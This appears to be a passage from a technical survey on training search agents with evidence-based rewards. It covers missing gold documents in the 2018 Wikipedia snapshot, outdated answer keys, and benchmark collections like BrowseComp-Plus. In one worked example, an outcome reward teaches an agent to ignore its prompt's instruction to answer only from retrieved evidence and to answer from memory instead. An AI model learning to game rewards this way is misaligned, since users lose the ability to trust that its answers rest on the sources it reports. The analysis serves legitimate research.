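In 332 of the 768 saved groups, all five rollouts had the same answer score. Coverage with dependencies varied within 63 of these tied groups and produced an update in each. This number was the same at every positive weight Huang and colleagues tried, as their equation predicts. An answer-matching bonus, which depends on whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer, produced updates in 49 of the tied groups.

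In 183 of the 332 groups, every rollout scored zero. Each bonus produced updates in 35 of these groups, and such updates are the main reason for using the bonus. In each of the other 149 groups, the rollouts tied at a score above zero. By subtraction, coverage with dependencies produced updates in 28 of those, so the situation in the worked example could have arisen in at most 28 of the 768 groups, or just under 4%.

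Huang and colleagues did not repeat this count for plain coverage. The count would probably be similar, since plain coverage exceeded coverage with dependencies at some point in only 310 of 7,680 training rollouts. They also did not check what caused the differences in the 28 groups. Some low-coverage rollouts may have used valid alternatives, and others may have guessed or remembered the answer.

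Ties may become more common as the agent improves. In a smaller sample from later in training, 77 of 128 groups (60%) were tied, compared with 43% in the main sample. Coverage with dependencies produced updates in 14 of the 77 tied groups.

A developer could also switch off the evidence credit in tied groups. When Huang and colleagues tested this with local coverage credit, average F1 fell from 54.34 to 54.02. Keeping the credit only in tied groups lowered it to 52.07. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups whose answers differed, and avoiding the problem in the worked example would lower F1 only slightly. With local answer matching, switching off the credit in tied groups lowered F1 more, from 53.51 to 52.07.

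The test removed the credit from all tied groups, including those where every answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues did not test a narrower rule that removes it only when every answer is right. That rule would keep the credit where partial progress is most informative, but the reward would no longer distinguish well-supported answers from lucky guesses.

### What the rewards improved

The strongest evidence for rewarding listed passages comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 14,000 questions with each reward. They tested it on 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks. Of these questions, 1,661 came from multi-hop benchmarks, whose questions need several facts, and 1,536 from single-hop benchmarks, whose questions mostly need one. The table gives average F1.

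| Training reward | All questions | Multi-hop | Single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 51.25 | 46.26 | 56.65 |
| Answer matching, added to the total reward | 52.66 | 48.38 | 57.28 |
| Coverage, added to the total reward | 52.64 | 48.40 | 57.22 |
| Answer matching, local credit | 53.51 | 49.33 | 58.03 |
| Coverage, local credit | 54.34 | 51.07 | 57.88 |

Answer matching needs no gold evidence set, so comparing its scores with those of coverage gives a rough measure of what the evidence lists contributed. When the bonus was part of the total reward, they contributed almost nothing, as the two averages differed by 0.02 points. With local credit, coverage was ahead by 0.83 points overall. It led by 1.74 points on the multi-hop benchmarks, while answer matching was slightly better on the single-hop ones.

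This pattern makes sense because answer matching misses intermediate facts. When a question needs only one fact, the document with the answer usually contains the evidence too.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether it matters which search receives the credit. They shuffled the nonzero credits among rollouts for the same question at the same search step, which kept the total the same but often assigned credit to the wrong query. Average F1 for coverage fell by 2.12 points to 52.22, with a loss of 3.73 points on multi-hop benchmarks and 0.39 on single-hop ones. For answer matching, average F1 fell by 3.12 points to 50.39, below the result for the outcome reward alone.

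The test shows that most of the gain depends on crediting the right search, which a missing label prevents. It also suggests some tolerance for error, because coverage with shuffled credit still scored 0.97 points above the outcome reward. That tolerance may not extend to missing labels, because a missing label always counts against the same document, while shuffling misplaces credit at random.

On 1,200 separate questions built in the same way as the training data, local coverage credit raised average measured coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%. The agent found none of the listed evidence on 551 questions, down from 616, and all of it on 167, up from 142. It made slightly more searches, 2.55 per question instead of 2.45. At the same level of coverage, the two agents answered about equally well, so the training seems to have improved the agent's searching more than its use of what it found.

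Those coverage figures rely on the same kind of list as the reward, so they would also rise if the agent had only learned to prefer listed passages to equally good unlisted ones. The improvement on the seven benchmarks counts against that explanation, because their scores depend only on the answers. In addition, 507 of the coverage test's 1,200 questions share some or all of their evidence with training questions.

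The effect of the evidence reward is harder to isolate in the other two designs. Goel and colleagues compared their agent with one trained by the Search-R1 method. Without their synthetic questions, their agent scored 0.441 on HotpotQA exact match, compared with 0.298 for the Search-R1 agent, and its recall of listed documents was 72.1%, compared with 56.3%. But they also changed the limits on how far each update can move the model, and they did not test the reward separately.

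The new training seems to have made the agent more consistent at finding the listed documents, without extending the range of those it could find. On MuSiQue, the new agent led in recall by 60.5% to 53.8% with a single attempt per question, but both agents reached 69.9% with eight.

Training under the SEEDS reward raised average exact match from 37.1 to 39.3, with mixed results across datasets. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus for opening listed pages. The agent did learn to earn the bonus. At the start of reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, it opened 42% of the listed pages it could see, and near the end it opened 88%. The share of its choices that counted as correct rose from 35% to 46%, though some of the choices counted as incorrect may have been valid alternatives.

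### How many unlisted passages were valid?

None of the three papers measured this. Huang and colleagues checked their data mainly for other faults. Of 87,171 candidate questions, they removed 168 whose evidence they could not locate properly in the collection and 297 whose chain of facts contained a shortcut. They also confirmed that each of the 52,435 evidence records in the selected data pointed to a passage the agent could retrieve. They built the questions from the same copy of Wikipedia that the agent searched, whereas SEEDS applied HotpotQA's titles to a separate 2018 copy, where a listed page can be missing. None of these checks involved searching for other passages that state the same facts.

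One of their examples contains such a passage. The question asks where an American historian of visual media has been a professor since 1966. The historian is Robert A. Rosenstone, and the answer is the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The annotation lists one passage to identify him and another, about his career, to name his employer.

The agent trained on the outcome reward found an introductory passage that identifies Rosenstone and also names Caltech. It then stopped searching and answered correctly, with a measured coverage of 0.5. The agent trained with local coverage credit found the same passage on its first search. Its second search retrieved the career passage, which raised its coverage to 1 and earned credit but did not change the answer.

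Huang and colleagues looked for pairs of rollouts in which the coverage-trained agent reached full coverage with fewer searches than the other agent. Three pairs qualified, and they used the first, so they did not choose this case to show a missing label. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the paragraph rule can reject a passage that contains the answer.

Goel and colleagues came close to collecting the necessary data. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their synthetic questions from sets of listed documents. To check each question, the model answered it twice, once from the listed documents and once from the first 40 results of a keyword search. The researchers kept the question if the two answers were similar enough. A question could pass even if none of the listed documents appeared among the 40 results, but they do not report how often that happened. Those questions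 would have been good places to look for valid alternatives to the listed documents, although the model might have answered some of them from memory.

The filter also did not test whether every listed document was necessary, although the instructions were to write questions that require all of them. If one was unnecessary, an agent that stopped after finding enough evidence would have lower recall, as in the Rosenstone example.

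In earlier work on the same kind of data, Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues trained a retriever for HotpotQA without evidence labels. They had it search for passages that contained the answer and checked those passages with a second model. The evidence it selected did not always match the annotation, but some of the mismatches were valid alternatives, like the one in the Rutgers example.

Their experiment also raises the question of how much training on the labels helps. On the HotpotQA questions they tested, the retriever found both listed pages among its first ten pairs 75.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the better of two retrievers trained on the labels.

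Alternatives to the listed evidence can be common within a single page. In *Mitigating False-Negative Contexts in Multi-Document Question Answering with Retrieval Marginalization*, Ni, Gardner and Dasigi (2021) checked 50 questions from IIRC, another dataset based on linked Wikipedia pages. For more than half of the questions, at least one unlisted sentence in the same document gave the same information as the listed evidence. Cho and Lee found a much lower rate, 1.4%, in their Wikipedia sample, but that sample was small and they counted only repetitions in a different passage.

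Title matching would accept all of those sentences because they are on the listed page, whereas the rule in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* would reject any in a different paragraph. Title matching may therefore produce fewer false negatives, but it can also reward irrelevant passages from the right page. Neither rule accepts evidence from a different page.

People who read the same documents do not always choose the same evidence. *HotpotQA* (2018) reports that crowdworkers agreed less often on the supporting sentences than on the answers. *XHotpotQA* (2026), which extends the dataset to several languages, acknowledges that a system may find another correct chain of evidence. It recommends that a future version accept reviewer-approved alternatives but keep the original labels so researchers can still compare results.

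Ni and colleagues dealt with the problem during training instead. Their model learns from several combinations of retrieved sentences, and training rewards it for the total probability it gives the correct answer across them. A sentence missing from the gold evidence can therefore gain weight if it leads to the correct answer. On HotpotQA, this method raised answer F1 by 4.1 points over the same model without it. The method requires a model that assigns a probability to each combination of sentences, so a developer could not simply add it to an agent that writes its own queries.

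## The 2018 Wikipedia snapshot: missing pages and outdated answers

Many developers of search agents pair older question sets with Wiki-18, a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The copy is missing some of the documents those question sets list, and some of the answers have changed since.

### Listed documents that the agent cannot retrieve

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* compared Wiki-18 with the supporting documents listed in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions that need several Wikipedia pages. Wiki-18 lacked 295,331 of these documents, so 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions drawn from the three sets had unreachable gold evidence.

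The paper does not specify whether the comparison used titles or text. If an editor renamed or rewrote a page before the snapshot, the listed version could count as absent even though Wiki-18 still contained the fact.

Under an outcome reward, a question that no rollout can answer leaves the model unchanged. But an agent trained by the Search-R1 method answered 1,697 of the affected questions correctly at least once in eight rollouts:

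| Correct rollouts out of eight | Questions | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,624 | None |
| One to seven | 866 | Correct rollouts become more likely, the others less likely |
| All eight | 831 | None |

The 866 questions with mixed results make up about 10% of the training set. With the other three training methods in the comparison, the number of such questions ranged from 698 to 890.

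Suppose the agent answers correctly from memory in two rollouts of one of these groups and reports in the other six that it could not find the answer. The two correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.62 and the others −0.54. Training then reinforces the searches in the correct rollouts, even though those searches found nothing useful, and makes the agent less likely to say that it lacks evidence. In this case, the agent gets a higher reward for ignoring the prompt's instruction to base its answer strictly on what it retrieved.

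An absent document lowers an evidence-coverage reward equally in every rollout, so subtracting the group's mean cancels the loss. Rollouts that find the other listed documents still score higher, but the reward does not measure how the agent arrived at the fact in the absent document.

### Adding the documents or removing the questions

To measure the damage, the researchers added all the missing documents to Wiki-18 and called the result Wiki-fixed. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on each collection with four methods. Unlike Search-R1, the other three also give credit to individual steps:

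- **GiGPO** compares steps from different rollouts that had reached a similar point.
- **IGPO** rewards a step for making the correct answer more probable to the model.
- **Tree-GRPO** compares branches that share the same opening steps.

They then repeated the training without the 3,321 affected questions. The table shows average exact match on 4,125 test questions. All the agents searched Wiki-fixed during the test.

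| Method | Trained on Wiki-18, all questions | Trained without the affected questions | Trained on Wiki-fixed, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.69 | 45.81 and 46.09 | 49.49 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 | 45.81 and 46.03 | 47.23 |
| IGPO | 43.70 | 46.84 and 47.87 | 49.12 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.00 and 44.89 | 44.63 |

The middle column has two scores because the researchers trained on both collections. The paper is inconsistent about which score belongs to which collection, but the two never differ by much more than one point.

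Training on the incomplete Wiki-18 collection lowered scores by 2.1 to 5.8 points. When the agents also had to search Wiki-18 during the test, the loss shrank to 3.7 points for Search-R1, 4.1 for IGPO and 0.9 for GiGPO, while Tree-GRPO did slightly better after training on Wiki-18. Better training helps an agent less if the evidence is also missing during the test.

Once the affected questions were removed, it made little difference which collection the agent trained on, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the missing documents caused the gap. Removing them also raised every method's score by 1.4 to 4.2 points over training on Wiki-18 with all the questions, even with 37% fewer questions to train on. The affected questions therefore seem to have harmed training as well as wasted computation.

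For three of the four methods, adding the documents worked better than removing the questions. Search-R1 gained more than three additional points, presumably because the agent could then learn from the 3,321 questions too.

The paper does not report repeated training runs, which would make these differences more convincing. Other settings had effects of similar size; doubling the number of questions per training batch from 32 to 64, for example, lowered IGPO's score from 49.12 to 44.11. The size of the loss for any one method is therefore uncertain, although all four methods did better with the complete collection when tested on it.

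### Did the correct answers come from memory?

The researchers call the 3,321 questions "inherently unanswerable" with Wiki-18 and suggest that the correct answers largely came from the model's memory. But they did not check whether the passages the model retrieved supported those answers. A question whose listed document is missing can still be answerable if another page states the same fact. The model may also have found part of the evidence and guessed the rest.

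The same model's accuracy without search roughly indicates how much it could have remembered. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, working from memory alone, correctly answered 31.6% of questions in HotpotQA, 30.0% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 12.1% in MuSiQue.

On the affected questions, between 28% and 48% of the Search-R1 agent's rollouts were correct. The lower figure assumes one correct rollout for each of the 866 mixed questions, and the upper figure assumes seven. Memory could therefore explain many of the correct answers, but it could explain all of them only if the true share were near the bottom of that range or the affected questions were unusually easy to remember. Zhang and colleagues also graded the answers with a language model, which is more lenient than exact match.

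Random guessing explains less. An agent guessing between two answers would almost always be right at least once in eight attempts, but would be right all eight times only 0.4% of the time. The actual agent was right all eight times on 25% of the affected questions.

When the researchers tested the same Search-R1 agent with and without the missing documents added to Wiki-18, the additions raised its exact match from 45.95% to 70.55% on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 50.77% to 57.92% on HotpotQA and from 21.47% to 27.02% on MuSiQue. The size of these gains suggests that Wiki-18 did not usually contain other passages that were just as good and as easy to find.

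They still overstate how often there were no alternatives. HotpotQA's crowdworkers wrote their questions from the listed documents, so those documents may match the agent's queries better than another page that states the same fact.

The improvement from removing the affected questions also favours the memory explanation. If most of the correct answers had come from valid alternative sources, the outcome reward would have trained the agent to search well on those questions, and removing them should not have helped.

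Memory therefore probably accounts for many of the correct answers, but some of the 1,697 questions may well have had valid alternative sources. Running those questions without search would show which ones the model could answer from memory, and annotators could then read what the agent had retrieved for the rest. This would take far less work than checking the whole training set, and it would give a direct estimate of how often questions counted as missing a document had valid evidence in another source.

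### Why recall of the listed documents fell

The same uncertainty affects another of the paper's results. The researchers took 2,000 questions that the agents had not trained on and split each agent's search into steps. At each step, they gave the search history to the untrained model and had it write the next query. They compared how many of the annotated documents this query retrieved with how many the agent's own query retrieved.

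| Method | Recall, untrained model's queries | Recall, trained agent's queries | Trained agent's exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.73% | 37.23% | 63.98% | 2.00 |
| GiGPO | 40.00% | 49.58% | 63.50% | 1.67 |
| IGPO | 43.62% | 43.09% | 66.08% | 3.00 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.55% | 39.76% | 59.50% | 2.05 |

The researchers conclude that training does not necessarily teach an agent to write better queries. Search-R1 training could well have made the queries worse, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the searches helped. When an agent can fill gaps from memory, this reward does little to improve its searches.

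Alternatively, the trained agent may have found valid pages that were not on the list. Of the documents it retrieved, 4.2% had already appeared in an earlier step, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model's queries. It therefore retrieved more varied documents, but the researchers did not judge whether the unlisted ones were useful.

The final answers are inconclusive. The Search-R1 and GiGPO agents answered about equally well despite a 12-point difference in recall. The Search-R1 agent may have used unlisted sources or its memory, or it may have compensated for its lower recall by searching more often.

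GiGPO's rise in recall is easier to explain as better searching. Its reward doesn't use the evidence list, so the agent could not have learned to seek listed documents for credit, as it might with the page-matching rewards. GiGPO also gives more credit to steps near the end of a rollout, which encourages short searches and makes each query more important. But recall could have risen if the agent switched from valid unlisted pages to listed ones, for example by staying closer to the wording of the question.

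### When the answer key is out of date

An answer can also change after annotators record it. One question used to train Search-R1 asks how many times the University of Georgia has won the championship of the Southeastern Conference, an American college sports league. The dataset's answer is 13, but Zhang and colleagues give the correct number as 16.

Suppose that an agent searches the live web for this answer in four rollouts:

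| Basis for the answer | Answer | Advantage if the key says 13 | Advantage if the key says 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university's current page | 16 | −0.87 | +0.87 |
| The current Wikipedia page | 16 | −0.87 | +0.87 |
| A newspaper article from 2018 | 13 | +0.87 | −0.87 |
| Memory, without a useful page | 13 | +0.87 | −0.87 |

The outdated answer key reverses the update for all four rollouts. Training makes the agent more likely to use an old article or its memory, and less likely to use a current page. The effect is the same for both current pages, even though one is on Wikipedia.

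The same answer key does less harm when the agent searches Wiki-18, because no page in the collection can include a title won after 2018. The agent usually earns the reward if it answers from the retrieved page, but not if it answers with a later total from memory. This may teach it to trust documents over its memory, which is often useful but becomes a problem when it later finds an old page on the live web.

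In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly old passages can influence a model. They selected questions whose answers can change from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage. For each model, they subtracted the share of responses that matched the old answer from the share that matched the current one. Adding the passages moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the old answers, lowering this difference from +2.67 points to −12.22.

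Zhang and colleagues argue that outdated and otherwise faulty answers also make training unstable. In Search-R1's public training logs, the reward collapses after about 160 steps, while their own agent's reward rises steadily. But their agent trained on different questions and searched a different collection, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of faulty answers. *RAGEN-2* attributes this kind of collapse to responses settling into a fixed template regardless of the question.

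### How many answers have changed?

Researchers have long known that the answers to some questions depend on the date. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier datasets that address this problem. SituatedQA (2021) places questions in a particular time and location, while FreshQA (2024) has 600 questions and distinguishes answers that change quickly from those that change slowly.

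The older question sets make no such distinction. TriviaQA, a 2017 collection of trivia questions, includes a question about who the current Attorney General for England and Wales is. The listed answer is Dominic Grieve, but by 2025 Richard Hermer held the post. HotpotQA includes a question about which Italian club a footballer is on loan from, and that answer has changed too.

Two audits together give a rough estimate of how common outdated answers are in training data. In the first, Zhang and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check the questions used to train Search-R1. These come from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. The model reported a problem with 20.64% of them:

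| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on time | 12.75% |
| The question is unclear | 4.71% |
| The answer is factually wrong | 2.82% |
| The question mixes languages | 0.36% |

A time-dependent answer has not necessarily changed, so 12.75% is not the share of outdated answers. The model may also have misclassified many questions. When Pletenev and colleagues tested how well it separated stable from changeable answers, its weighted F1 in English was 0.815, compared with 0.637 for random labels. Their instructions differed from those in the audit, so its accuracy in the audit could have been higher or lower.

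The second audit measured how many time-dependent answers had changed. Jiang and colleagues searched for current answers and compared them with the original answer keys. By 19 July 2025, 24.19% of the time-dependent answers in NQ, 37.05% in TriviaQA and 63.78% in BoolQ no longer matched.

Errors in the new answers probably inflate these figures. The searches were automatic, and when people checked 105 results, 89.52% accurately reflected the evidence found. If the other 10.48% were wrong and always differed from the original answer key, about 15% of the original answers to time-dependent NQ questions would actually be outdated.

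Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' 12.75% by the range of 15% to 24% suggests that 2% to 3% of Search-R1's training questions have outdated answers. This assumes that HotpotQA's answers become outdated at about the same rate as NQ's. Outdated answers seem much rarer than missing evidence, which affected 37% of the sampled questions in the three multi-hop sets, but each outdated answer can reverse the reward for a correct answer.

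How often that happens depends on how often the agent gives the current answer. Even without search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave an up-to-date answer that counted as wrong under the old answer key on 12.41% of the time-dependent NQ questions. An agent with access to the live web would probably give such answers more often.

### DeepResearcher: old questions on the live web

A search agent can be penalised for using sources outside an old copy of Wikipedia when its reference answers are outdated or its evidence labels cover only pages in that copy. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that is vulnerable only to outdated answers. The agent searches Google and chooses which pages to open. Its 80,000 training questions come from NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA.

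The reward is −1 if the response has the wrong format, and otherwise the answer's F1 score. It isn't based on a list of evidence, so the agent can get the same reward whether it finds the answer on a university website or on Wikipedia.

Zheng and colleagues tried to avoid outdated answers by having another language model remove time-dependent questions, such as one asking for the current CEO of Apple. Before training, they also had the model answer each question ten times without search, and removed the question if any answer contained the reference answer. This second filter addresses the memory problem in the Wiki-18 experiments, because the agent is less likely to earn a reward for an answer it already knew.

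The paper describes these filters only for the training questions, so outdated answers may remain in the tests. The table compares the paper's agent with a Search-R1 agent that searched a local copy of Wikipedia. A language model graded the answers against the original answer keys.

| Test set | Search-R1, local Wikipedia | DeepResearcher, live web |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 85.0% |
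| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 47.9% | 66.6% |

Outdated answers do not seem to have hurt DeepResearcher, the live-web agent, very much. TriviaQA's time-dependent answers had changed more often than NQ's, yet the agent's lead was larger on TriviaQA. Wording may have mattered more on NQ, where DeepResearcher's F1 was lower than Search-R1's (39.6 against 45.4) even though the grader accepted slightly more of DeepResearcher's answers.

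The biggest difference was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where adding the missing documents to Wiki-18 had also helped the most. R1-Searcher, which searched the live web but only for Wikipedia pages, scored 65.8%, almost as high as DeepResearcher. This suggests that gaps in the local copy, rather than a need for other websites, explain much of the difference. The three agents were also trained differently, which could explain some of it.

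An agent that searches the live web can still find an outdated page. In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a search for California's minimum wage that returns a 2021 article with an old rate. Adding a date filter leads to a government page from 2025. The researchers trained an agent to use date filters and other search operators, and its use of them rose from 10% to 75% of cases.

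Their reward still depends on the old question sets, so it can favor outdated answers if any remain. An agent that gives the reference answer earns 0.8 for correctness and can earn another 0.2 for using search operators effectively. If the reference answer is outdated, an agent that uses a date filter to find the current answer can earn at most 0.2, while one that finds the old answer without any operators earns 0.8.

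### Filtering, refreshing and dating the answers

Filtering is the simplest repair, but it also removes many good questions. By the estimates above, a developer would have to discard about 13% of Search-R1's questions to remove the 2% to 3% with outdated answers. The discarded questions are also the ones where a current source matters most, so the agent would get little practice choosing a recent page over an old one.

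A specialised classifier could make the filter more accurate. Pletenev and colleagues trained one on questions that linguists had labelled as stable or changeable. Its weighted F1 in English was 0.913, compared with 0.885 for the best general-purpose language model they tested.

Refreshing the answers would keep the questions, but automatic updates introduce new errors. If 15 of 100 time-dependent NQ questions had outdated answers and the search for current answers were wrong 10.48% of the time, the update would correct about 13 outdated answers and replace about 9 correct ones with errors. People would need to check the changes to make the update worthwhile.

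Updated answers also go out of date. The original answer to an NQ question about which city will host the next Winter Olympics is Beijing. Pletenev and colleagues give Milan as the answer in 2025, but the Milan games took place in February 2026, so that answer is now wrong too.

Adding a date to a question keeps its answer from going out of date. An agent can answer "How many SEC championships had Georgia won by the end of 2018?" from a current page that lists the titles by year. But the developer has to know when the original answer was correct, and the dataset's release date may not be a reliable guide. Pletenev and colleagues list NQ as a 2015 dataset, while Jiang and colleagues date it to July 2019. Adding 2015 to the question about the next Winter Olympics would have made "Beijing" wrong, because the next Games were then due in Pyeongchang.

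If the listed web page has changed since 2018, the developer needs a saved copy of the old version as well as a date, because a date does not correct the evidence label.

### Freezing the collection or inventing one

A frozen collection keeps the documents from changing while the agent trains, and it saves money. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one pass over 30,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and three searches per rollout, requires 720,000 searches and costs more than $500 on a commercial search service. Developers have built fixed collections for newer web questions for similar reasons.

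Freezing works best when the questions, answers and documents all come from the same date. Wiki-fixed restores the documents that annotators had listed, but adds no other valid sources. It may also combine different versions of the same page if an older version counted as missing.

Zhang and colleagues used no real pages for most of their training. They generated a fictional world of about 3,600 people, places and organisations, with one encyclopedia-style document for each. They then wrote 15 search queries for every relationship between two of them, and kept the relationship only if at least five of the queries retrieved the target document. From these relationships, they produced about 41,000 questions for $50 in total.

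This prevents both problems with Wiki-18, because the agent can find the evidence for every question and the answers cannot go out of date. The model also cannot have learned the answers before training, since the people and places do not exist.

The agent's skills carried over to real questions. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.56% on seven standard question sets, compared with 52.63% for the best Search-R1 agent of the same size. Clean data may not explain the whole difference, because Search-R1's own score varied from 39.67% to 52.63% depending on the starting model and the training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also followed the synthetic training with a final 200 steps that used real questions and a local copy of Wikipedia, to accustom the agent to real documents.

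The fictional world is also simpler than the web because all its documents come from one consistent set of facts, and the instructions for writing them forbid contradictions. An agent trained there can learn to find a document and follow a chain of facts, but it never has to decide which of two pages is out of date.

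## Fixed document collections for hard web questions

A copy of Wikipedia can stand in for the web when the questions came from Wikipedia, but not for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI that require persistent searching across many sites. One question asks for the birthplace of an author whose book was translated into more than 25 languages and was a contender for an award created in the 2000s. The other clue is that the previous year's award went to a book by someone born in the city where this author grew up.

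BrowseComp provides only questions and answers, and agents search the live web. Search results change over time, so agents tested in different months face different tasks. Researchers also cannot tell how much of a score is due to the agent and how much to the search engine. *CAFE* (2026), which trains search agents with feedback on their rollouts, describes live search as realistic but hard to control or reproduce. Without a gold evidence set, nobody can identify which documents an agent missed.

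### How BrowseComp-Plus gathered its evidence

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents for these questions, with a list of evidence for each question. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and had it search the web for supporting pages. The model returned a table that matched each clue with a web address and a passage.

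| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 |
| o3 returned usable evidence | 1,142 |
| A program could download every cited page | 1,005 |
| Annotators confirmed the evidence | 830 |

The annotators were 14 university students. They marked the text that supported each clue, then judged whether the documents together were enough for a person to answer the whole question. If not, they searched the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question. Annotators who checked samples of each other's work agreed over 80% of the time on average.

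A question has on average 6.1 evidence documents, each supporting at least part of it. On average, 2.9 of these contain the final answer, and Chen and colleagues call only those "gold". A gold document doesn't have to state the answer outright. If the question is how many publications an author has, a homepage that lists seven counts, even if the number 7 never appears.

The lists are sufficient for almost every question. When GPT-4.1 received all the listed documents, it answered 93.5% of questions correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents also answered the rest. But the annotators could stop once every clue had support, so the lists may be incomplete. They also depend heavily on o3's searches. With the better of two retrievers, 91.8% of the documents that o3 cited were on the list, compared with 83.4% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. Perhaps o3 favours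 the kind of page it had proposed for the list, or perhaps it was more selective, since it cited fewer documents per answer.

The download step may also have narrowed the range of sources. Chen and colleagues dropped a question if even one cited page could not be downloaded. o3 had made up some of the failed URLs, but others led to real pages that were hard to download automatically, so sites with such pages are probably underrepresented.

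### Valid pages among the distractors

A collection of only evidence would be too easy to search. To add distractors, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then sent these to Google and collected up to 100 results per query. The final collection has an average of 76 distractors per question.

The main text of the paper describes no check on whether a distractor supports one of the clues. Some may well do so, because the queries targeted the clues. For example, a search for the winners of a book award could return several pages that name the right winner. If only one of them is listed as evidence, the others count as irrelevant. An LLM relevance judge could screen all the question-distractor pairs, since there are only about 63,000, and people could then review the pages it flags, much as experts re-examined the passages for BRIGHT-Pro.

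In one experiment, Chen and colleagues expanded the collection to 9.8 million documents by adding pages from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. The share of listed evidence that the best retriever placed in its top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new pages ranked above the listed ones may have been false negatives, meaning evidence missing from the list. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how much unlisted evidence the wider web might add.

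Most of the new pages were probably not equally good substitutes, because answers also got worse. With that retriever, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% for an agent running on Qwen3-32B and from 10.4% to 8.3% for a Search-R1 agent. But both agents usually searched only once or twice and saw only the first 512 tokens of each result, so a stronger agent might have made better use of the new pages.

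### A Wikipedia version and a web-scale version

BrowseComp-Wikipedia (2026) contains 232 questions derived from BrowseComp for which people verified evidence in Wikipedia. *CORE* (2026), a paper on managing long searches, runs them on a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023. The labels for these questions contain 388 pairs of a question and a relevant document, an average of 1.7 documents per question, compared with 6.1 in BrowseComp-Plus.

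This design excludes newspapers, university and company websites, government records and personal homepages like the one with seven publications. The 2023 copy also excludes Wikipedia in other languages and anything added later. An agent restricted to this collection cannot be penalised for using an outside source, because it never sees one. But the labels cover only documents in the collection, so they would not suit a reward for training an agent on the open web.

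A third version instead tests BrowseComp-Plus questions on ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents assembled independently of the benchmark. According to *CORE*, a question is kept only if an automatic check, a separate agent and human reviewers confirm that ClimbMix supports every step of its reasoning. ClimbMix is closer to what an agent would find on the web, but it has over 5,000 times as many documents as BrowseComp-Plus, so an unlisted copy of a fact could appear in far more places.

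### How Chroma generated training tasks

Developers need far more than 830 questions for training, and annotating them by hand would be slow. Chroma (2026), a company that makes a search database, trained its agent Context-1 on more than 8,000 generated tasks. The agent has 20 billion parameters and returns a ranked list of documents for another model to use. Since it doesn't write an answer, an outcome reward would require running that second model after every rollout. Chroma decided against this because of the cost, and because the second model could be the source of a wrong answer. The evidence labels therefore determine almost the entire reward.

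To create a web task, a language model starts from a random Wikipedia title, browses the web and collects pages with distinctive facts. It then writes deliberately vague clues, a question and an answer. One task describes the Great Synagogue of Brussels without naming it and asks for its inauguration date. The evidence includes a guide to Jewish heritage in Europe, a Wikipedia article on Belgium's Jewish community and another on an ocean liner launched in the year the synagogue was completed.

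To verify a task, a model copies the words on each page that support a clue, along with the matching words in the clue. An ordinary program checks that the quotation appears on the page. Chroma discards the task if any page lacks a matching quotation or if no page contains the answer. A human checker then only needs to compare short quotations. On 256 web tasks, the model and the human agreed 84.4% of the time, but Chroma does not say which kind of mistake was more common.

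Chroma also collects ten distractors per task and removes any that contain the answer. This prevents one kind of false negative, although the model agreed with people on only 84% of these checks. The filter checks for the final answer, so it would keep a page that confirms the ocean liner's launch date but does not mention the synagogue. It also deletes valid pages instead of adding them to the evidence list, so the agent trains on a collection where few pages beyond the listed ones give the answer, while many might on the open web.

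Financial tasks use company filings from 2025, which often repeat the same figure. For these tasks, Chroma searched for additional passages that satisfy each clue. It found that 67.3% of 17,064 clues appeared in more than one passage and document, close to the 63.2% that Cho and Lee measured for facts in financial filings. Without this search, the evidence lists for those clues would have been incomplete. For datasets with such copies, the reward counts a fact as found if the agent returns any of its passages. Chroma describes no similar search for web tasks.

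For patent tasks, the correct documents are the earlier patents that an examiner cited when rejecting a claim, and the distractors are similar patents that the examiner did not cite. As with citation lists in PaSa, an uncited patent may be just as relevant, because an examiner needs only enough patents to justify the rejection. Chroma tries to make the cited patent the only correct one by adding some of that patent's technical details to the task.

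### When additional evidence lowers the score

Under a reward based only on coverage, a missing label costs nothing if the agent also finds the listed document. Context-1 and *Harness-1* use a score that includes precision, so a valid unlisted document can also reduce the reward when the agent returns it alongside the listed ones. If P is precision and R is recall, the score is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

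A higher β gives recall more weight. At β = 2, recall has four times the weight of precision. The table shows the score for a question with two listed documents.

| Documents returned | Precision | Recall | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
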